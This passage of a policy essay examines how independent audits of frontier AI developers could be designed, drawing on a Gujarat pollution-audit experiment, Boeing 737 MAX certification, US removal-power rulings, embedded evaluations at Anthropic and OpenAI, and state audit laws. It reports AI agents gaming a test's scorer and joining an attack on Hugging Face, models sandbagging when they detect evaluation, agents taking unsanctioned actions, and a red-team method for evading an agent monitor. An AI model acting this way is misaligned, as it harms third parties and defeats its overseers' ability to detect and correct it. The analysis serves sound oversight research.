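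Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for 2009 and 2010. Each of these plants had to accept a randomly chosen auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat visits, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half. The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

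Towards the end, the colleges also checked a sample of plants still under the old rules. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80%.

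Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the plant had neither chosen nor paid them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. This may be the most useful result for designing AI audits, because it suggests that hiring a reputable firm is not enough.

Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this effect, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters. They probably did so because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of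 cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants seem to have responded to honest audits when they expected the regulator to act on them.

The plants under the new rules received all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this part helped. The study lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors over a longer period. According to 3ie, a funder of the study, the results persuaded the regulator to approve changes to its scheme in 2012. The research network J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes guidelines issued in 2015 that require random assignment.

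### From 473 factories to about five AI developers

An AI evaluator that needs a developer's next contract faces the same temptation as a Gujarat auditor, and losing one client would hurt it more than it would hurt the auditor because there are only about five large developers to work for. Taking away the developer's choice of evaluator would depart from normal business practice. The audited party hired the auditor directly in every market Duflo and colleagues knew of.

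A lottery works less well with few reviewers. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. If only three organisations could competently test a frontier model for dangerous autonomy, a developer assigned one at random each year would get each of them about every third year. The evaluators would have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, and a public body would find it hard to disqualify one of them when it had only two others. The public body might do better to choose the reviewers itself, mix staff from several organisations in each team, and have a second team repeat part of the work.

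Repeating the work is also harder in AI. Chemists agree on how to measure particles in chimney gas, and the law sets a limit for the reading. A second team of AI evaluators with the same access as the first could rerun a fixed test on a saved copy of a model, and this would expose invented or selectively reported results. But there is no agreed measure of whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Two honest teams might disagree, and a public body could not pay them for accuracy without knowing which was right.

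Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that had cut off utilities to about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. Under the Accord, an AI auditor's report goes to a committee of the developer's own board.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the power to refuse to certify Boeing's 737 MAX and to ground it. It certified the aircraft in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives a detailed account of how the FAA came to approve the aircraft. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation.

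The FAA had delegated much of the work of reviewing the design to Boeing employees called authorised representatives, who checked whether systems met the FAA's requirements. This made practical sense because they knew the aircraft and the agency had too few engineers to check everything itself. But Boeing selected these representatives, paid them and controlled their careers, and most could expect to keep working there after the project ended.

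The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS. It could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, based on a single sensor reading. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator and judged the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that a pilot will respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives knew of this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

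In June 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, emphasising it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 one raised concerns about how pilots would cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing did not properly address the 2016 concerns, and the representative did not pass them to the FAA. Faulty sensor readings and repeated activation were central to both crashes.

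In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's stabiliser at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

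Some representatives had asked the right questions, so indifference to safety does not fully explain why they said nothing to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some omissions also broke no rule. Boeing had no legal duty to disclose the simulator result, for instance, and both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations.

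The committee also found capture among the FAA's own managers. They had overruled the agency's specialists at Boeing's urging, in one case over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2020, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 43% thought the agency delegated too much to industry. One party's staff wrote the House report, but the surveys give its criticism some independent support. The FAA was also slow to use its power to halt flights. It left the MAX flying after the first crash and grounded it three days after the second, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

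Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must approve the employees whom large manufacturers select for delegated work and assign them advisers from its own staff. Supervisors who interfere with these employees risk civil penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and the FAA may not pay its staff bonuses for meeting manufacturers' schedules. For two years, the Act also restricts former FAA engineers from dealing with the agency on behalf of a manufacturer they used to oversee.

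However, Boeing still pays the representatives. In February 2024, an expert panel convened under the Act reported that a reorganisation at Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could end up in a similar position unless a body other than the developer selects them, pays them and receives their reports directly.

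### Where the experts work

Experts who can review frontier models are scarce, but the developer does not have to choose them, pay them or be able to dismiss them. Defenders of industry-led review argue that most people who understand these models work for the companies that build them, so any competent reviewer will have come from the industry or may want to join it. They are largely right. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI before he became head of safety at the US government institute that later became CAISI, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, joined Anthropic after leaving. These moves do not show that either person acted improperly, and banning all such moves would make recruitment very hard.

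Higher pay would help a public reviewer recruit and keep specialists. American bank supervisors and the Securities and Exchange Commission already have their own pay scales, which help them compete for staff with the firms they oversee. A public reviewer of AI systems probably couldn't match the largest offers from AI companies, but it would not need many people. Two hundred specialists at an average of $1 million a year would cost $200 million, a small fraction of what the companies are spending on data centres. Public resentment of such salaries may be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

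Companies could also lend staff to the reviewer, as nuclear operators lend them to INPO. Borrowed staff bring current knowledge, but they have a reason to protect the employer they will return to. An engineer on loan from one AI developer would also have a motive to be harsh when inspecting a direct rival, and would have access to its valuable secrets. Borrowed staff could safely help design tests, while permanent staff who had sold their shares in AI companies made the decisions about particular models.

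Pooled fees would break the link between what a company pays and the result it gets. Every developer would pay a compulsory levy into a common fund that finances the reviewer. The Gujarat study does not show how well this works with industry money, because Duflo and colleagues filled the central fund with money raised for their research. American drug makers have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1992, but the agency negotiates the terms with industry every five years and accepts target dates for its decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were later withdrawn for safety reasons more often. FDA staff disputed the data. Even so, a legislature that wants a levy on AI developers would be wise to set the rate itself and not to negotiate review times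 with those who pay it.

A single agency can also assign its examiners to developers at random and rotate them after a few years. For a similar reason, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one plant. With so few developers, rotation cannot prevent familiarity for long, but it can keep an examiner's career from depending on good relations with one company. These safeguards would matter as much for the licensed private verifiers that some bills propose as for a body funded by the industry.

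### Independence from the president

A reviewer that is independent of the industry may still depend on the current administration. It might want a model released quickly for economic or military reasons, or might want to punish a company that defied it. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 came four months after the company refused a Pentagon demand, and the timing invites suspicion of retaliation whether or not the order was justified.

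For most of the past century, Congress tried to keep politics out of certain agencies by letting the president dismiss their leaders only for causes such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld this protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners anyway, without alleging misconduct. The reason given in their dismissal letters was that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities", according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026). One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, challenged her dismissal, and the case reached the Supreme Court.

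She lost on 29 June 2026, when the Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not restrict the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners, and overruled the 1935 decision. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president alone, who must be able to remove at will the officers who exercise it. The ruling affects the Accord because any case against a company that falsely claimed to comply would have to come from the FTC, and the president who signed the Accord can now dismiss the FTC's commissioners at will.

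Congress very probably cannot protect the heads of a new AI agency from being fired by the president without cause if the agency has real power over developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court counted three activities as executive: making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them inside the agency, and suing them in federal court on behalf of the United States. An agency that could refuse a release or order a halt would almost certainly do at least one of these.

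On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new agency would not have. It left open whether specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court can have similar protection. The 1935 decision now covers only an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". A body that only studied models and published its findings would have the best claim to this exception, though a power to compel access might weaken that claim. A federal AI reviewer could perhaps have protection from dismissal or the power to refuse a release, but probably not both.

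Dismissal at will has a democratic justification, because officials who can shut down a business should answer to someone voters elected. A president could also use it to remove an agency head who had become too close to the developers. But it offers no protection when the president is the one pressing for a release.

Congress still controls how an agency makes its decisions. The Congressional Research Service lists several options, such as requiring Senate consent for more posts, a minimum number of members before the agency can act, or a supermajority vote. On a commission split almost evenly between the two parties, a supermajority needs at least one vote from the minority party. But such rules can slow an agency down or prevent it from acting at all.

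The effect of empty seats depends on what the law allows when the agency has too few members to act. If developers need permission to release a model, every release is blocked. But if a model can stay in use until the agency orders a halt, a president can disable the agency by leaving its seats empty. Congress could require a supermajority to approve a model against the advice of the agency's own testers, but only a simple majority to halt one.

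Congress could also protect the findings by requiring the agency to publish its testers' report before its head makes a decision. A head who overruled the testers, as FAA managers overruled their specialists, would then have to do so in public. It is less clear whether Congress can still protect the testers' jobs, because the Court did not settle how far its reasoning extends to lower-ranking officials. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling may affect even ordinary civil-service tenure. States can still protect the heads of their own agencies, because the decision concerns only the federal executive, but Congress could override the state AI laws those agencies enforce.

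## What outside audits can see and what they can change

A reviewer that neither a company nor a president can dismiss still needs enough access to find the dangers. Outsiders have tested frontier models for several years, mostly by sending them questions and tasks over the internet. In 2026 some of them began to work inside the developers' offices, and Illinois became the first American state to require audits of large developers. None of these reviewers can forbid a developer to train, use or release a model.

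### Capability, compliance and adequacy

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a frontier developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep access to non-public information. Much of the outside work that AI companies commission is narrower. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of models that confirm or add evidence to claims about critical abilities and safeguards.

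An outside auditor of an AI company may be doing one of three jobs. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can write working code to exploit a security hole. A compliance check compares the company's conduct with its own written policy. In a judgement of adequacy, the auditor assesses whether the policy would keep the risk acceptably low if the company followed it perfectly.

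Suppose a developer's policy is to test each model's hacking ability before release and add safeguards to any model that solves more than 70% of a set of tasks. A new model solves 60%, and the company releases it without the safeguards. An auditor checks the records, repeats the test, gets the same score and reports full compliance. The policy may still be bad. A model that solves 60% of the tasks might be able to break into many corporate networks, and the policy doesn't cover unreleased prototypes that staff use, such as the one behind the attack on Hugging Face.

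Compliance checks also make it easier for developers to pass by promising less. They are still worth having because a company can break a good policy, and without a check outsiders might learn of the breach only from a leak or an accident.

### Degrees of access

A tester with an ordinary account can see what a product does for customers and which requests it refuses. But if the model declines to write an exploit, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the ability or a safeguard stopped it. The tester also cannot learn anything about the company's unreleased models through the public interface.

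The developer can resolve the first problem by switching off the filters or supplying a version of the model that does not refuse. The tester can then measure what the model could do for someone who had stolen it or bypassed its safeguards. But a low score may only mean that the tester lacked the skill to elicit the ability, or that the model detected the test and deliberately underperformed. Testing a model through an interface also leaves out the company's servers, passwords and internal tools, so nobody could have discovered the agents' message board at OpenAI by sending questions to GPT-5.6 Sol.

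Deeper access covers a model's weights, the numerical activity inside it as it works, and records of how the company trained it. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain that testing the finished model may not be enough, because a tendency to pursue hidden aims can grow during training and then become hidden when the model stops spelling out its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. A reviewer who can test copies saved during training might catch the tendency while it is still visible. In OpenAI's o3, for instance, signs in the model's written reasoning that it knew it was under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training.

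Even auditors with complete access can reach the wrong conclusion. Charnock and colleagues cite a strongly reward-seeking Anthropic model that was markedly prone to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in the model.

Auditors can learn from interviews how a company works in practice. A written procedure may require an engineer to review every alarm, but the engineer can explain that most alarms are false and that nobody looks at them on weekends. Staff also sometimes tell auditors about worries they have not raised with their managers. Others will say less than they know, especially if they think their employer will find out who talked, so auditors need records to compare with what people say.

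Reviewers have the fullest access when they are permanently on site. American nuclear plants have at least two resident federal inspectors each, and the country's largest banks have examiners on their premises all year. A permanent reviewer can watch a system change, investigate an incident without negotiating a new contract, and check months later whether a repair still works. The company also has less opportunity to make things look better for an inspection. Charnock and colleagues add that on-site work can protect secrets better than remote testing, because reviewers use the company's own devices and don't need to take sensitive material away. There is still a danger that reviewers will grow too close to the company.

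Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and method into four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Main access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system through an interface, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states about itself |
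| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not deceiving anyone |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
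| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As at level 3, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a way to cheat that the system's designers failed to foresee |

An auditor at level 1 might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that it followed its release procedure, which can expose sloppiness and selective reporting of favourable results. A company trying to hide a training run would probably succeed at levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3 or above. Level 4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty.

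In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible but might become so during 2027 with heavy investment. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

A narrow audit can mislead readers even when all its findings are accurate. Brundage and colleagues describe auditors who study a company's best-behaved product while a riskier system runs elsewhere, and findings that go out of date when someone adds a tool or relaxes a filter. They also warn that components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, as happened in OpenAI's training runs once agents could exchange messages through Artifactory.

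### METR at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitor covered only traffic that an earlier step had labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The tester could change one setting to make an agent's traffic look like something else, and the monitor would then probably never examine it. A bug also prevented the monitor from covering subagents, which handle parts of an agent's task. Some fairly basic tricks evaded detection even in traffic the monitor did examine.

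METR considered the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that this kind of access is useful, because a tester using only the public interface could hardly have known the label existed.

METR described the exercise in its 2026 Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies answered METR's questions about their models' abilities, their internal use of AI and their monitoring, and METR tested some of their internal models. It found that the companies differed in how thoroughly they tracked their own use of computing power, so some may be slow to notice an agent using more without permission. But questionnaire answers depend heavily on the honesty and knowledge of the people who give them. METR's account of the Anthropic exercise also doesn't cover whether staff responded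 properly to the monitor's alarms. At OpenAI in June, responders let the test continue after an alarm went off.

Charnock and colleagues credit the Anthropic visit with finding previously unknown weaknesses, but not with changing a decision to train or release a model, which it was never meant to do.

The investigation after the Hugging Face incident was larger, but METR and Redwood Research worked under tighter limits. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, after planning for two. They received transcripts of what the agents had done, asked how OpenAI had assembled them, and obtained a fuller set when the first proved inadequate. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure. There was so much material that they had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, and these agents were often unreliable.

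METR's report of 26 August estimated that about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It found that a main motive for the attack was to understand how the test's scoring program worked. This finding matters for how OpenAI trains its models as well as how it secures its network, because a model strongly focused on the scorer may look for it again in the next test.

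It is hard to attribute any of OpenAI's decisions to the review. By the time METR published, OpenAI had already stopped using the model mainly responsible and announced its August pause in training. It began its largest planned run two days later. The investigators may have influenced the company in private while working there, but neither could have made OpenAI wait for their conclusions before restarting.

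### AISI's tests by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models when companies agree to give it access. It is part of the British government but has no legal power to require that access or to keep a model off the market.

Such tests can change a company's plans. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that it had given AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, versions of its models with and without safeguards, together with internal documents about how the safeguards worked. The testers found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards that works across many harmful topics. By its own account, Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards instead of just blocking that method. These were favourable conditions for a reviewer with no authority, because the company wanted to know about the flaw and could repair it without giving up the product. The tests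 could not show how Anthropic used its models internally or whether it had a riskier model it had not submitted.

AISI's own testing carries risks too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI recorded nineteen occasions, across ten evaluation runs, on which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. A body with deep access to dangerous models therefore needs containment as good as what it expects from developers.

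### The embedded-evaluator pledges of September 2026

Amodei pledged to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic and give them desks, company laptops and much the same permissions as its internal risk assessors. Altman matched this with a pledge of employee-like access at OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

In September, Charnock and colleagues proposed that evaluators in such an arrangement examine the monitoring of internal agents, the controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of models throughout their development. The work should be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A developer could refuse a request for information only if it gave the evaluator a specific reason, and could redact sensitive details but not findings that were merely unwelcome. Serious concerns would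 go to the company's board or another oversight body and, as the practice matured, to a government body if the company failed to deal with them.

Anthropic has come fairly close to this. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The team has six members, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without its prior approval. Anthropic may remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may publicly describe the removals and say whether it thinks they are justified.

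Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, with less access at the lower ones. METR was the only evaluator in the highest tier when the scheme began. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest. It carries out narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Readers therefore need to know the evaluators' tier to judge a claim that "independent evaluators" have examined a model.

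OpenAI's version is more restrictive. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors. METR is to examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes this work as two separate assessments. Goodfire is to analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

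Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo will ask whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of an outside audit's terms. From early December, Transluce staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They can see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and a large number of transcripts. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on any request for further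 access. Transluce says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access. It may not publish results about internal-only models. The July attack came mainly from an internal-only model, so the public could learn least about the systems where the worst known failure occurred.

Researchers complained that the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. In an NPR report carried by Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well deter someone with a serious complaint. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask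 to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for acting voluntarily, but agreed that it had not kept Altman's pledge.

These pilots may still turn up important faults. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027, but it can go ahead only if OpenAI consents to it and to its terms.

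### Audit duties in law

Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to undergo audits, but only of one kind. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later.

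The company must then hire an independent auditor every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the auditor's task as checking compliance with the Act and assessing the company's internal controls for it. The Act requires each company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so much of the audit consists of checking the company against its own framework, and the developer with the 70% threshold could pass. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) likewise says the audits confirm that companies meet their own standards.

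The Act has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But the company still selects the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat before the experiment there. The auditor cannot hold back a model after a bad report. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act and that members of the public cannot sue under it.

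California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also applies to large frontier developers but requires no independent audit. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so state officials learn what the company has concluded about itself. The attorney general can seek fines for violations, and employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can sue. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing fast, but conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for outside assessment.

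Two other Californian bills focused on auditors. SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and its early versions offered developers with a certificate some protection in court. Certification was to be voluntary, so a developer that expected to fail could choose not to apply. AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, proposed a state register of AI auditors, standards for their conduct and a channel for reporting their misconduct. It would have regulated auditors without requiring frontier developers to commission audits. By July 2026, neither bill had created a duty in California like the one in Illinois.

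New York's legislature passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but negotiators removed it after months of talks in which, according to the NYU Stern Center, industry had heavy influence. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for large frontier developers, which must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and there is no auditor whose adverse findings could start a case. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits nationally. OpenAI backed that part of the bill in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

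The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for tests of models, while Illinois calls for checks on companies. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's binding AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to signatories whose models the Act classes as carrying systemic risk. The Act's duties for such models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

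Signatories must have both their own staff and qualified, independent external evaluators test these models. They can skip the external tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The second exception may matter in practice because there are so few qualified evaluators. The company considers a bad result in its own risk assessment, and it has promised to proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. The evaluator has no veto, though the Commission can ultimately restrict a model.

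Few other governments go even this far. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, counting the EU as one. Outside the EU, they found no binding requirement for developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the bodies set up to evaluate AI had any power to act on the results.

### Pressure from insurers, investors, courts and the public

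A finding with no legal force can still hurt a company if other people act on it, as insurers have done before. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, inspected the industrial boilers it insured, which gave owners who wanted cover a reason to make repairs. Brundage and colleagues hope insurers will play a similar role in AI. They want governments to settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to have explicit cover.

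Oversight by insurers is still a proposal, and there is no record yet of an insurer making a frontier developer change a model. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, and one explosion rarely caused another. A severe failure of a widely used AI model might produce claims from thousands of customers at once, and insurers have few past cases to use in setting prices. Insurance therefore seems better suited to the everyday faults of AI products than to loss of control.

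Investors also have reasons to read an audit. OpenAI wrote that the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and investors would rather learn about weak containment before such an incident. But they also profit when a company releases a strong model early, so they will probably press for cheap repairs more readily than for a long delay. Governments could press harder by refusing to buy from developers that lack a satisfactory audit, which Brundage and colleagues also recommend.

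An independent report can supply evidence in court that a company knew about a danger. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". A judge may eventually impose penalties or order changes, but the case began four months after the break-in.

The risk of lawsuits can also make companies less willing to let auditors in. Charnock and colleagues note that a federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that volunteers for a thorough audit may create evidence against itself that a rival can avoid by declining one. This disadvantage is a strong argument for making audits compulsory, even where the auditor has no power to block a release.

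Publicity has had the quickest effect so far. Altman's promise gave critics a standard for judging OpenAI's pilots, and the assessors published their terms, so everyone could see how the pilots differed from the promise. Publicity may well lead to better access, but it is less effective at stopping a particular model, because few readers can judge a technical dispute and the company can say it has fixed the problem.

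An audit without a veto therefore works best on faults that a developer can repair without giving up much. The gaps in Anthropic's monitoring and the jailbreak that led it to redesign its safeguards were both of this kind. An audit is less likely to work when the remedy is to abandon a valuable training run or hold back a model for months. The people who receive the finding then have to weigh it against their own schedule. Insurers, investors and courts are unlikely to act in time, given that the agents at OpenAI needed only three days to carry out their attack on Hugging Face.

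Sending serious findings directly to someone who can stop the work would help. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has authority to halt a release and will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, so a warning from that pilot could lead it to do so. But the committee belongs to the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, and it is unclear whether its authority over releases covers a prototype that the company never intends to release. If METR's team at Anthropic concluded that a training run had become dangerous, it could warn the company immediately and the public soon afterwards, but it would have no authority to end the run.

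## When permission in advance is better than liability afterwards

An evaluator who can only warn leaves the decision with the developer. A government that wants more influence can require the developer to get permission first, or it can let the developer proceed and hold it liable for any harm. Liability is the main approach in most industries. A furniture maker needs no licence to sell a new chair, but it may have to pay a customer's medical bills if the chair collapses.

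Under liability, officials don't need to know which precautions a company should take, because a company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Requiring permission in advance is worth the extra cost only where this incentive fails.

### Shavell's four considerations

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell named four considerations that help decide between liability and regulation: whether the company or the public authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm in full, whether its victims would sue, and what each system costs to administer.

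Companies' better knowledge of their own risks is usually a reason to prefer liability. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), assumes that a regulator knows the spread of danger across an industry but not how dangerous each company is. The regulator therefore sets one standard for all of them, which makes the safer companies spend too much on precautions and lets the more dangerous ones spend too little. AI developers also know more than officials about their own models, but there are only about five large developers, so a reviewer could study each one and would not need to set a single standard for all of them.

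Developers also miss some risks. OpenAI's staff took about two months to understand what their agents were doing with the message board. A public body that examines every developer's models may notice a shared danger before any one company does. Shavell extends his model to show that regulation can then correct for companies that underestimate it.

A strong reason not to rely on liability for catastrophes is that a company cannot pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) is about companies that are "judgment proof", meaning that they cannot pay everything a court orders them to pay. In its model, such a company takes the precautions that would be right if the harm were only q × min(harm, assets), where q is the probability that someone sues. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has an AI system that could do $500 billion of damage. If victims are certain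 to sue, the developer takes precautions as if the damage were $50 billion, and would do the same if it were $5 trillion. If there is an even chance that nobody sues, the figure falls to $25 billion, a twentieth of the $500 billion harm.

Insurance can increase the money available to pay for damage. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI perils seen so far, but those perils are far smaller than a $500 billion catastrophe. The paper also restates a proposal for strict but limited liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if nobody proves it was careless. A limit makes the risk easier to insure, but it leaves the developer with no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that limit.

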